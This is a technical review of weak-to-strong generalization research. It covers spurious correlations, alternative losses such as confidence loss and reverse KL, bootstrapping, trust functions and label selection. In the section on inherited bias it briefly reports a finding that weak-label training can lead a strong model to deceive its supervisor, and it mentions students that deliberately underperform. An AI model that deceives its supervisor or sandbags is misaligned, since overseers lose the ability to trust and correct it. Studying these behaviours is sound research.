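A spurious correlation is a link between the answer and some feature that does not determine it. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may learn to rely on the background. It then does well on the majority of images but badly on the minority, such as those of cows in deserts.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what a student learns from a supervisor with this problem. Two minority shares matter: the share a in the supervisor's correctly labelled training data, and the share b in the data that it labels for the student. Their theory covers linear models that can both express the truth, with the student needing less data to learn it. In the simplest case, the two models represent the background in completely different ways and there are plenty of weak labels.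 If t is the minority share in the test data, the errors are then proportional to

supervisor: p + m(t − a)²

student: 1 + m(b − a)².

Here m measures how far apart the two groups are, and p is larger when the supervisor's features entangle the object with its background in more dimensions. The supervisor's errors are smallest on data with the same mix of groups as its training set. The student learns the supervisor's average behaviour on a different mix, and that behaviour gets worse as the two mixes diverge.

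Suppose a is 0.4 and the test data are evenly balanced, so t is 0.5. If we set p = 5 and m = 100 for illustration, the supervisor's error is 5 + 1 = 6. If the student's data have the same mix as the supervisor's, the student's error is 1. If b is 0.1 instead, the student's error is 1 + 9 = 10, and it does worse than its supervisor no matter how many weak labels it gets.

Liu and colleagues then tested image classifiers on four datasets. They used five pretrained vision models in various pairs and trained only the final classifier of each.

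| Dataset | What the model must identify | Misleading feature | Minority share in the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Age | Gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Object | Background | 0% |

Students gained more as their own data became more balanced if the supervisor had also trained on balanced data. When the supervisor had trained on the original imbalanced data, students outperformed it on all four datasets if their data were equally imbalanced, but the gain shrank as their data became more balanced. This held for average accuracy and, where the dataset had a clear worst group, for accuracy on that group too. Balancing the student's data alone is therefore not a safe correction, because it can give the student more of the examples that its supervisor labels badly.

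Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining the student on only the weakly labelled examples where it was most confident. They also replaced the usual loss with (1 − p^q)/q, where p is now the probability that the student gives the weak label. This loss penalizes the student much less for confidently disagreeing with the weak label. If the student gives the weak label a probability of 0.01 and q is 0.7, the loss is about 1.4, compared with 4.6 for the usual one.

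They tried this in the two mismatched settings, where only the supervisor's or only the student's data was balanced. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and setting. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. Accuracy on the worst group rose by a relative 21.1% on Waterbirds, 3.8% on BFFHQ and 7.7% on BG-COCO.

The method does not require labels for which examples belong to the minority. When the supervisor's data were imbalanced and the student's were balanced, selecting confident examples mattered much more than the new loss. The selection discarded more of the minority than of the majority, which brought the student's data closer to the supervisor's mix. Even so, accuracy on the worst group improved on average.

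Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure completely if the minority group is small. An experimenter needs the accuracy of all three models on each group, and a record of how the supervisor's training data differ from the student's.

### Inherited bias and unsafe behaviour

A student can become more accurate than its supervisor and still inherit its bias. Suppose a weak supervisor wrongly flags 20% of harmless messages in one dialect and 5% in another. A student that flags 15% and 1% is better for speakers of both, but the difference between the dialects has only fallen from 15 points to 14. PGR calculated on overall accuracy would look like a success. Comparing the difference between dialects for the supervisor, student and ceiling shows whether the student closed that gap too.

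The BFFHQ experiment is a direct test of this kind, because gender was the misleading feature. Studies of ordinary distillation, where the student is the weaker model, also give reason for concern. Liu and colleagues cite several in which distillation worsened performance on minority groups.

The evidence on other kinds of behaviour is more mixed. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) that passed on desirable properties from weak models to strong ones, including fairness, privacy and resistance to adversarial inputs. It also cites Yang and colleagues (2024), who found that training on weak labels can lead a strong model to deceive its supervisor. Deception differs from copying because the supervisor did not demonstrate it. A later section covers the related problem of a student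 that deliberately underperforms.

### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar data

A supervisor may do well on data like its training data but badly on the data it has to label. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) measures the shift between the two as the increase in a model's average loss from the supervisor's training source to the student's. Students trained with plain fine-tuning rarely used their abilities as fully under a shift as they did without one.

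This problem differs from the one in the reward-model study described earlier, where the student's training data did not match the test data. A single low score could result from either problem. Researchers could detect the first by measuring the supervisor's accuracy on a small sample of correctly labelled examples from the student's source, and the second by comparing ceiling models trained on each source.

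The data may also differ in difficulty, as in the chess experiment with easy puzzles. Burns and colleagues ran a similar test on language tasks, again with correct labels. They rated each example's difficulty by the smallest model that got it right, provided that all larger models did too. They kept the number of training examples fixed and varied only the maximum difficulty.

Including harder examples generally improved accuracy, so a supervisor who labels only easy cases tends to produce a less accurate student, even if every label is correct. But large models trained on easy examples often did well, and small models could get worse when the training data included examples beyond their ability.

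People and small models may find different questions hard. In place of human ratings, the researchers had GPT-4 pick the easier example in each pair, then trained models on the easiest 30% or 50%. In these preliminary tests, accuracy rose more steeply with model size than in the main experiments. But the ratings were crude. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, though the extra context may have made some of them easier for small models. Noisy ratings would let some hard examples into the easy set and make generalization look better than it was.

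### Why refining the labels may not be enough

Label refinement uses the strong model to rewrite the weak labels before training on them. For example, a prompt might show the strong model several questions with the supervisor's answers and ask it to answer a new one. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, neither training on weak labels nor refining them converges on the truth, even with unlimited data. They assume that:

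- each answer comes from a hidden concept, such as a persona or a way of solving a problem;
- the strong model already gives the right answers within each concept but uses the concepts in the wrong proportions;
- the weak supervisor uses the right proportions but gives biased answers within each concept, and the strong model does not know the exact bias;
- nobody can observe the concepts or the correct answers for the target task.

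A short period of fine-tuning can be modeled as a compromise between the strong model's original answers and the weak labels. Suppose the right answer is 1.0, the strong model's original answers average 1.4, and the weak labels average 0.9. With equal weight on both, the student settles at 1.15, and more data only brings it closer to that value. A weight of one-fifth on the original answers would give 1.0, but finding that weight requires knowing the right answer.

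In refinement, the strong model infers the concept from the supervisor's answers and then relabels the questions itself, which avoids copying the supervisor's errors directly. But if the model infers the right concept only 90% of the time, a tenth of the new labels come from a wrong concept, and relabelling more questions does not change that share.

The inference improves when the concepts are easy to distinguish. If the strong model corrects one weak label at a time, the weight on a wrong concept falls exponentially with the squared distance between the supervisor's typical answer and the answer expected under that concept. A large bias in the weak labels can cancel this advantage by making the right concept look unlikely.

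Their result is compatible with weak-to-strong generalization, because a student that never reaches the truth can still outperform its supervisor, which is all the misfit theorem guarantees. The information needed to reach the truth may also still be available. Somerstep and colleagues describe a third procedure that estimates the concepts in both sets of answers, matches them, and combines the supervisor's proportions with the strong model's answers. It converges on the truth if the concepts are distinct and the supervisor's bias is too small to cause a wrong match. They consider it impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

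A simplified experiment compared three methods for teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona using labels from four small models. Training on the weak labels made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona. The third method grouped the strong model's own answers into clusters and fine-tuned it on the cluster closest to the weak labels, which transferred the persona without reducing accuracy. The experiment starts with a mixture of two distinct personas, as the theory assumes, so it provides little evidence about tasks without such clear clusters.

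In a second test, on GSM8K mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no reasoning ability from the labels of three small models. Refined labels worked better, but not as well as answers written by GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o is more capable than the student, the student may have learned new skills from its answers as well as using skills it already had. Training on the correct solutions that come with the dataset would give a fairer ceiling. If accuracy levelled off clearly below that ceiling as the experimenter added more refined labels, the remaining error would come from the labels themselves and not from having too few of them.

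## Changing the training objective and the sequence of models

An experimenter can change how the student trains while keeping the same weak labels. Burns and colleagues tried many such changes in 2023, and three clearly helped. A confidence loss worked best on the language datasets, bootstrapping worked best on chess, and extra training on unlabelled text worked best for reward modelling. None worked on every kind of task, and the researchers present them as proofs of concept, not as methods to deploy.

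### The confidence loss

The confidence loss trains the student partly on the weak labels and partly on its own current answers. For a yes-or-no task, let p be the student's probability of "yes", y the weak label and L(p, y) the ordinary loss. At each step, the training code rounds p to a hard answer h, which is 1 if p is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The new loss is

L_conf = (1 − α)·L(p, y) + α·L(p, h),

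where the weight α determines how much the student's own answer counts. The ordinary loss is linear in the label, so this is the same as training on one mixed label, (1 − α)y + αh.

Suppose the weak label is 0.7, the student gives 0.2, which rounds to 0, and α is 0.75. The training target is then 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. Plain fine-tuning would push the student towards "yes" with a strength of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, whereas the confidence loss pushes it towards "no" with a strength of 0.025. With α at 0.5, the target would be 0.35, and the student would still be pushed towards "yes", but with a strength of only 0.15. If the student had given 0.8 instead, which rounds to 1, the target with α at 0.75 would be 0.925. Training therefore also makes the student more certain where it agrees with the supervisor.

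Once α reaches 0.5, a single weak label can no longer move the student across a threshold of 0.5, because even a fully confident "yes" gives a mixed label of at most 0.5 when h is 0. The student can then change its answer only through what it learns from other examples. This is a reason to introduce the term gradually, since the student has not yet learned the task at the start of training and the loss would reinforce whatever it happened to answer. Burns and colleagues therefore raised α linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, to a final value of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

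#### The adaptive threshold

Burns and colleagues reset t for every batch, instead of fixing it at 0.5, so that exactly half of the student's predictions were above it. In a batch of 32, the 16 examples with the highest p get h = 1 and the other 16 get h = 0. With a fixed threshold, if the student started to answer "yes" too often, most of its predictions would be rounded to 1, and the loss would strengthen the tendency. Balancing made little or no difference for most datasets and model pairs, but it helped considerably in a few cases.

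Half is the right share only when the two answers are equally common. Otherwise, the experimenter has to estimate the share from the weak supervisor's predictions. EleutherAI processed one example at a time and set t to the median of the latest 32 predictions, which is convenient when memory is limited.

Balancing is practical only for tasks with few possible answers. A batch of 32 chess puzzles may have nearly 32 different best moves, so there is no expected share for each. The problem is greater for written responses, because almost every one is unique. Without balancing, nothing stops the loss from amplifying an early bias toward some answers. Burns and colleagues saw negative results from simpler confidence terms when they did not balance the classes, or when the training data were highly imbalanced.

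Results on open-ended writing also give reason for caution. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) used the confidence loss as a baseline for training chat models and scored them on two benchmarks of open-ended requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 38.3 before any weak-to-strong training and 29.0 after training with the confidence loss. Llama3-8B-Instruct fell from 29.4 to 18.5.

#### When it helps

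With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4, trained under a GPT-2-level supervisor, performed at close to GPT-3.5 level on these tasks. They had tuned the method only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so tuning on GPT-4 cannot explain the gain.

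The benefit depends on the size of the gap between student and supervisor. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with plain fine-tuning. The loss also didn't help on datasets where larger models did worse even with ground truth. One would expect this from the mixed label, because the loss strengthens the student's disagreements with its supervisor whether or not they are right. If the two models are about equally good, the student's disagreements are wrong about as often as right.

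EleutherAI's models, at 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, fall in the range where Burns and colleagues had seen little effect. The confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets, and chance alone would produce 16 or more wins only about 1.3% of the time. A paired t-test on the size of the differences gave weaker evidence (p = .135), as did a rank-based test (p = .079), because the drops on the other five datasets tended to be larger than the gains. An experimenter working at this scale can expect a small gain on a typical dataset and an occasional larger drop.

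EleutherAI also tried two losses related to the confidence loss, but neither was convincingly better than the ordinary loss. One replaces h with the student's unrounded prediction, which amounts to penalizing uncertainty. The other trains only on examples where the student is still unsure.

### Other losses

Burns and colleagues also tested a product confidence loss. Its target for each answer is proportional to the weak label's probability times the student's. If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, the products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for "yes" and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for "no", so the target for "yes" is 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37. In preliminary tests, this loss beat plain fine-tuning on two language tasks but did much worse than the main confidence loss. It might be easier to adapt to written answers because it doesn't compare examples within a batch.

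#### Reverse KL divergence

Most of the objectives that researchers proposed in 2025 change how the loss measures the distance between student and weak label. Reverse KL swaps the two arguments of the KL divergence that ordinary training minimizes, so that the student's predictions come first:

p log(p/y) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − y)).

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* that reverse KL suits flawed labels better than the ordinary loss. A supervisor choosing among many answers may give some probability to bad ones. The ordinary loss makes the student cover all the answers, including the bad ones, whereas reverse KL lets it concentrate on the supervisor's most probable answer.

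That argument concerns tasks with many answers, but their experiments have only two. With two answers, both losses are smallest when p equals y, so any advantage has to come from the path that training takes or from labels the student cannot fit. The path does differ. Reverse KL pushes the student's raw output with a strength of

p(1 − p)·[log(y/(1 − y)) − log(p/(1 − p))].

When the weak label is 0.7 and the student predicts 0.2, the gradient of the reverse KL loss with respect to the student's logit has magnitude 0.36, compared with 0.5 for ordinary cross-entropy. When the student predicts 0.01, the magnitudes are 0.05 and 0.69. Reverse KL therefore has little effect on predictions the student is already confident in, whether they are right or wrong.

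Reverse cross-entropy is similar but omits the second logarithm. It keeps pushing the student past p = y until the student is certain, so it treats the soft label as a hard one, weighted by the supervisor's confidence. Under this weighting, a weak label of 0.5 has no effect.

Yao, Yang and colleagues trained reward models on public comparisons of harmlessness and helpfulness, with 4,000 weak labels per dataset and three random seeds. Across six pairs of GPT-2 models and two datasets, reverse KL did better than ordinary KL in all 12 cases, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. Even with the changed loss, the student did worse than its supervisor in two of the 12 cases. On the harmlessness data, reverse cross-entropy also did better than ordinary cross-entropy when both included the confidence term.

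Reverse KL also has some theoretical support, because it is the version that the misfit bound for classification covers. With a finite number of weak labels, the bound of Yao, Yang and colleagues has extra terms inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so halving them takes four times as many labels, compared with sixteen times as many in the regression bound. The classification bound still requires a convex set of student functions, which a fully fine-tuned language model does not have, and the researchers warn that reverse KL could amplify extreme noise or a supervisor's bias.

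#### A family of divergences

KL and reverse KL are both f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, tested six f-divergences on the same two datasets with GPT-2 models. On ordinary weak labels, the results were about the same as with cross-entropy. Reverse KL and Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of KL and reverse KL, were the most likely to improve on cross-entropy.

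The differences between the losses grew when the researchers inverted 10% to 40% of the weak labels, replacing y with 1 − y. Cross-entropy became markedly worse, and the Hellinger distance performed best, sometimes by as much as three points over the next best loss. The Hellinger distance has an upper limit, so a single bad label can't dominate training as it can with cross-entropy, which grows without limit as the student becomes more confident that the label is wrong.

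However, random inversions are a kind of error that students already resist well. The advantage also shrank when the loss included the confidence term. Yao, Xu and colleagues prove that any two of these divergences lead to the same solution if the experimenter transforms the confidence term in the right way. In practice the right transformation is unknown, so the choice of divergence still has some effect.

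Xu and colleagues combine reverse and ordinary cross-entropy in one loss, which switches between them according to how far the weak label is from 0.5.

#### A comparison on the same data

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) tests several of these losses under the same conditions, as baselines for a method that selects labels. The student was always Qwen-14B. The tasks were SciQ, yes-or-no reading comprehension (BoolQ) and commonsense questions about short texts (CosmosQA). The table gives PGR in percent, with a simple average in the last column.

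| Loss | SciQ, GPT-2 supervisor | BoolQ, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B supervisor | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46 | 4 | 21 | 45 | 18 | 21 | 26 |
| Confidence | 61 | −11 | 27 | 59 | 33 | 21 | 32 |
| Product confidence | 59 | −16 | 28 | 58 | 32 | 36 | 33 |
| Adaptive confidence | 32 | −8 | 3 | 60 | 26 | 9 | 20 |
| Reverse KL | 48 | 6 | 31 | 50 | 34 | 31 | 33 |
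| Jensen–Shannon | 53 | 4 | 21 | 52 | 40 | 26 | 33 |

The adaptive loss is a variant of the confidence loss that Guo and colleagues (2024) designed for image models. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is an f-divergence that compares each of two distributions with their average.

Four of the five alternatives have nearly the same average, six or seven points above the ordinary loss. Only reverse KL improved on the ordinary loss in every column, though often by little. The confidence losses gained more where they worked, but on BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor they left the student less accurate than its supervisor. Plain fine-tuning had barely beaten the supervisor there, so the student probably had few good answers of its own for the confidence losses to reinforce.

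Differences within the last three task columns deserve little weight. The gap between supervisor and ceiling on these tasks was only about 10 points of accuracy, so a one-point difference changes PGR by roughly 10 points. On SciQ, for example, the five alternatives all scored between 88.6% and 89.6%.

Changing the loss adds almost no overhead, since it needs no additional model or data. On this evidence, reverse KL is a reasonable default for small and medium models, and the confidence loss is better for a much larger student on a balanced yes-or-no task. The reverse KL experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters, well below the scale at which the confidence loss produced its largest gains.

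### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Bootstrapping trains a series of increasingly strong models instead of going directly from the weak supervisor to the final student. The supervisor labels data for a slightly stronger model, which then labels new data for the next, and so on up to the final student. This follows an old idea in alignment research, that people could align a model only slightly more capable than themselves and then use it to help align the next.

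Burns and colleagues tried this on chess, where plain fine-tuning had worked best when the gap between supervisor and student was small. They put two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student, for three rounds of weak-to-strong training. Each round used 50,000 new puzzles, so a full run, including the supervisor's own training set, took 200,000 puzzles instead of 100,000. Only the supervisor's 50,000 needed correct answers. PGR rose, most of all for the largest students. Accuracy also kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off with plain fine-tuning.

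An invented example shows why the result depends on the task. The supervisor scores 20%, and three progressively larger models have ceilings of 30%, 40% and 50%. If a direct step to the largest model recovers a tenth of the gap, the student scores 23%. If each small step recovers 40% of its gap, the three students score 24%, 30% and 38%. The language datasets showed the reverse pattern, with a higher PGR for larger gaps. In that case, if a direct step recovers half the gap and each small step recovers a fifth, the direct step gives 35% and the three small steps give 30%.

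In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling, where PGR was low whatever the size of the gap. If every step in the example recovered a tenth of the gap, the final student would score about 26%, compared with 23% without bootstrapping, so bootstrapping should give a small gain even when PGR is low. The experiments may have been too noisy to detect it. Another possible reason is that an intermediate model passes on some of the original supervisor's mistakes, which would make its labels harder to improve on than those of an equally accurate model trained on ground truth.

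Using new data in each round matters for the same reason as the original split. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* used a baseline that needs half as much unlabelled data, because its one intermediate model relabels the data it was trained on. The intermediate model was, for example, a DINO ResNet-50 between AlexNet and the ViT-B/8, or Qwen2.5-3B between the 0.5B and 7B models. Reusing the data gives the intermediate model less opportunity to correct its supervisor's errors.

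EleutherAI tested a version in which the model stays the same size. It trained the student, had it relabel its own training set, and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. A copy that imitated these labels perfectly would do no worse than the first student, and it might overfit less to the original supervisor. Two rounds did not consistently improve performance. EleutherAI also warns that over many rounds the student might drift towards whatever concept is most salient to it, even if that concept has nothing to do with the task.

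Bootstrapping is worth the extra models and data if PGR falls steeply as the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model widens. An experimenter should check this first on a similar task with known answers.

### Extra training on unlabelled task text

Generative fine-tuning trains the student to predict the next token in unlabeled text from the task, before the usual fine-tuning on weak labels. The aim is to make the relevant concept more salient. Burns and colleagues took the idea from earlier work in which a language model trained on online reviews came to represent sentiment clearly without training on any sentiment labels.

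They applied it to the ChatGPT comparisons, training on every conversation together with each of its candidate responses. These included the responses raters had ranked lowest, and the model did not see the rankings, so in principle this step revealed nothing about the raters' preferences. It produced the gain of about 10 to 20 points of PGR described earlier. PGR also improved when the supervisors received the extra training, so the gain did not depend on giving the student an advantage over its supervisor.

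The main remaining doubt is the possible leak from responses that people or stronger models wrote. A useful control would train another student on the same amount of text from unrelated conversations. If that student gained as much, familiarity with the format would explain the gain better than the salience of what raters prefer.

The method requires one more pass through the text for the student and another for the ceiling model. It needs no extra labels and is not specific to reward modelling, though Burns and colleagues left other tasks to future work. Yao, Wang and colleagues found that general pretraining beyond an early stage added little on public preference data. If the ChatGPT gain is not due to leakage, training on text close to the task may help even when further general pretraining no longer does.

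### Changes that did not help

Most of the other changes gave no consistent improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training.

| Change | Purpose | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight decay or dropout | Make the supervisor's errors harder to fit | Burns and colleagues |
| Low-rank updates (LoRA), at several ranks | Limit how much fine-tuning can change each layer | Burns and colleagues |
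| Generalized cross-entropy | Reduce the influence of labels the student confidently rejects | Burns and colleagues |
| Random noise added to the weak labels | Make the supervisor harder to imitate | Burns and colleagues |
| Linear probe first, then all layers | Protect the pretrained features | Burns and colleagues |
| Averaging the weights over the course of training | Reach a more stable solution | Burns and colleagues |
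| Penalty for answering rephrased questions differently | Make the student's answers consistent | Burns and colleagues |
| Uncertainty penalty, or training only on unsure examples | Let the student keep its confident answers | EleutherAI |
| Retraining on the student's own labels | Reduce overfitting to the supervisor | EleutherAI |

These results do not rule the methods out, because Burns and colleagues ran only preliminary tests and did not fully tune each method. Liu and colleagues later used a loss of the same form as generalized cross-entropy on spurious correlations with some success, although in one of their settings selecting confident examples mattered much more than the loss.

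The regularization methods may have failed because large students were already poor at imitating small supervisors, so a general restraint on learning could remove only a little more imitation while also slowing the learning the student needed. The confidence loss is more selective because it weakens the supervisor's influence mainly where the two disagree. Burns and colleagues expect regularization to matter more for students that can fit the weak labels well, which may include models good at predicting human judgements.

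Linear probes on frozen features are a fast first test of a new objective. Burns and colleagues first saw the benefits of both the confidence loss and bootstrapping in probe experiments, and the trends were broadly similar under full fine-tuning. A new objective still needs to be tested with full fine-tuning, because two simpler confidence terms that helped in the probe experiments generally did less well than the main confidence loss when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model.

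## Selecting, improving or replacing the weak labels

Experimenters can change the weak labels as well as how the strong model trains on them. They can discard the labels most likely to be wrong, help the supervisor judge better before it labels the data, or have the strong model label the data instead.

### Keeping the most confident labels

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tried the simplest filter, training students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the weak supervisor was most confident. Confidence was a reasonable guide to accuracy because the supervisors were usually well calibrated (about 90% of the labels with a probability of 0.9 were right). But the filter helped only when the weak labels were very bad, for example 60% accurate, and stopped helping at about 70% to 80% accuracy on both language tasks and chess.

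A likely reason is that filtering removes correctly labeled examples along with mistakes. Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 examples with 60% accuracy, and its most confident tenth are 85% accurate. Keeping only that tenth cuts the share of mistakes from 40% to 15%. If the accuracies are 80% and 95%, the share falls only from 20% to 5%, but the filter still removes 9,000 examples, and the student might not have learned many of those mistakes anyway. The remaining examples also tend to be easy. And a supervisor may be most confident about mistakes it makes consistently, which this filter would keep.

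### Trust functions

A model's internal representations can show that an answer is wrong even when its output probabilities do not. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use this in a neural trust function, a small network that estimates the probability that a weak label is right from the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of the answer. They train the network on the supervisor's answers to questions from a related dataset, each marked right or wrong against the known answer. They then use it, without retraining, to score weak labels on a new dataset, and train the student on the highest-scoring labels.

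The table compares students trained on equal numbers of examples. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| Task | Supervisor and student | Untrained | Random weak labels | Most confident | Most trusted | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
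| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Mathematics | Gemma3-1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |

The trusted labels produced the best weakly supervised student in every row. Their advantage was small for the Qwen models in mathematics, where training on random weak labels already came close to training on ground truth. In the last row, random and confident labels both made the student worse than before training, while trusted labels recovered about 89% of the gain from ground truth (the paper reports 92%). The OLMo2 chess students remained 13 points short of ground truth.

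The trust function's general-knowledge results may be inflated. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, and tested it on five other benchmarks. With Qwen3-0.6B as supervisor, its ROC AUC was at least 0.997 on OpenBookQA and the two parts of ARC, but only 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. They attribute its strong performance to the size of the MMLU training data, about 100,000 examples. That size matches MMLU's auxiliary training set, which includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. The trust function may therefore have learned from some of the questions it later filtered, so the SciQ and SocialIQA figures are a safer guide to its performance on new questions.

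This concern does not apply to chess, where the puzzles used to train the trust function were separate from those it filtered. The Qwen supervisor solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, but about 95% of the labels the filter kept were right. The filter tended to keep easier puzzles, so the researchers also trained students on random weak labels with the same mix of difficulty. The 14B student trained this way solved 35.9%, less than with an ordinary random sample, so easier puzzles alone do not explain the gain.

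Filtering also made bootstrapping more useful in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess experiments, which used a chain of Qwen models. With filtered labels, the final 14B student solved 48.2% of the test puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the 0.6B supervisor. Without filtering, the chain raised the score only from 38.1% to 39.1%.

#### What a trust function needs

A trust function needs labelled data from a similar task. In one chess test, its ROC AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. A function trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions scored 0.56, barely better than guessing. Trust functions also need the supervisor's internal representations, which researchers can read from a model but not from a person.

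The number of labels to keep is another choice that may require ground truth. In the general-knowledge experiments, the researchers set it by counting how many weak labels were right, up to a limit of 2,000. For practical use they suggest a small sample of correct labels from the new dataset. If n labels in the sample score above some threshold and a share r of them are wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate above that threshold is at most

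r + √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

With n = 1,000, r = 4% and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 7.9%. In the paper's test, a threshold chosen to allow at most 10% errors kept 16.1% of the labels, and the actual error rate stayed below 10%. The bound applies to a threshold fixed in advance, so trying many thresholds and keeping the most permissive one weakens the guarantee.

### Filtering with probes trained on weak labels

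EleutherAI tried to find bad labels without ground truth. It trained probes to predict the weak labels from the middle layer of the pretrained student model, then discarded the 10% of examples where the probe's prediction differed most from the label. One probe was a logistic regression, and another predicted each label from the example's 50 nearest neighbours. EleutherAI also tried TopoFilter, a published method that searches for connected clusters of examples with the same label.

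All three filters did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. Training the student on the probes' predictions instead of the weak labels also did poorly, as did using those predictions directly as answers. The probe methods occasionally beat the ordinary student on a dataset, but EleutherAI found no layer or setting that was clearly better.

These probes could learn the supervisor's errors that are easy to imitate. The filter would then keep those labels and mostly catch isolated errors, which students already resist well. A trust function learns from correct answers to related questions, so it can recognize a consistent mistake. But the two methods also use different models, so comparing them does not show which difference matters. A better test would train the same probe once on weak labels and once on correct labels from a related task.

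### Training on easy examples alone

Filters tend to keep easy examples, so their value depends partly on how much a student can learn about hard examples from easy ones. Burns and colleagues tested this on its own in the chess experiment described earlier, which used correct solutions to easy puzzles. They varied the highest puzzle rating allowed in training from 800 to 1300. Each training set had 50,000 puzzles, except at the 800 cut-off, where only 25,000 were available.

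Even the models trained on the easiest puzzles did well on average. They generally outperformed the untrained model on puzzles harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or higher, but not on the hardest puzzles. A higher average can therefore hide a lack of progress on the problems that a supervisor cannot solve, so experimenters should report accuracy for each level of difficulty.

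The ratings measure difficulty imperfectly here because they reflect how hard people find a whole puzzle, while the models had to predict only the first move.

Easy-to-hard training also leaves out part of the original problem, because its labels are all correct. Its test questions are harder than its training questions, whereas in the main experiment the questions are alike and some labels are wrong. A person supervising a more capable model would probably face both difficulties, since their labels would be reliable on easy cases and unreliable on hard ones. Discarding the hard cases makes the model less likely to learn the person's mistakes, but it may then learn nothing about hard cases.

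### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

With several supervisors available, the most accurate one is the obvious choice. Li and Cai prove that it can be the wrong one, because a student does not inherit all of its supervisor's error. As in the misfit theorem, their main case is a linear student with fixed features and squared loss, which inherits only the part of the error that its features can express. The student's own error is therefore

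error with correct labels + inherited part of the supervisor's error.

Suppose a student trained on correct labels would have an error of 0.02. Supervisor A has an error of 0.30, and its student inherits 0.05 of that. Supervisor B has an error of 0.20, and its student inherits 0.15. B is more accurate than A, but its student has a higher error, 0.17 compared with 0.07.

The same reasoning applies to a weighted average of the two supervisors' labels. If their errors are uncorrelated, weighting each supervisor by its accuracy gives A 40% and B 60%, and the student inherits an error of 0.16 × 0.05 + 0.36 × 0.15 = 0.062. Weighting each supervisor inversely to the error the student inherits from it gives A 75% and B 25%, which reduces the inherited error to 0.0375.

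Unlabelled data cannot reveal these weights. In the two situations that Li and Cai construct with identical unlabelled data, the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and the reverse in the other. But a small number of correct labels is enough to choose well. With n such labels, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most

v²d/n,

where v² limits the average squared size of the labels for any given input and d is at most the number of supervisors minus one. With five supervisors, v² = 1 and 400 correct labels, the limit is 0.01. The number of features in the student does not enter the formula.

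In this theory, training a student on a mixture of the supervisors' labels gives the same result as training one student per supervisor and mixing their predictions. An experimenter could therefore train each student once, then use the correct labels to choose among the students or set the mixing weights. The two methods match exactly only when a student's predictions depend linearly on its labels, which is not the case in ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model.

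All the experiments use synthetic data. In one constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when errors were structured and 0.70 when they were spread evenly in all directions. It is not known whether real language models differ this much. Comparing the actual students on a few correct labels makes sense even without the theory, because it measures what the experimenter wants to know.

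### Better labels through debate or several supervisors

Debate is meant to make a question easier for the supervisor to judge. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two auxiliary models based on Qwen-7B argue opposite sides of whether a proposed answer to a SciQ question is correct. Each writes an explanation and revises it over several rounds in response to the other's. The weak supervisor receives the two final explanations and labels the answer, and the strong student trains on these labels.

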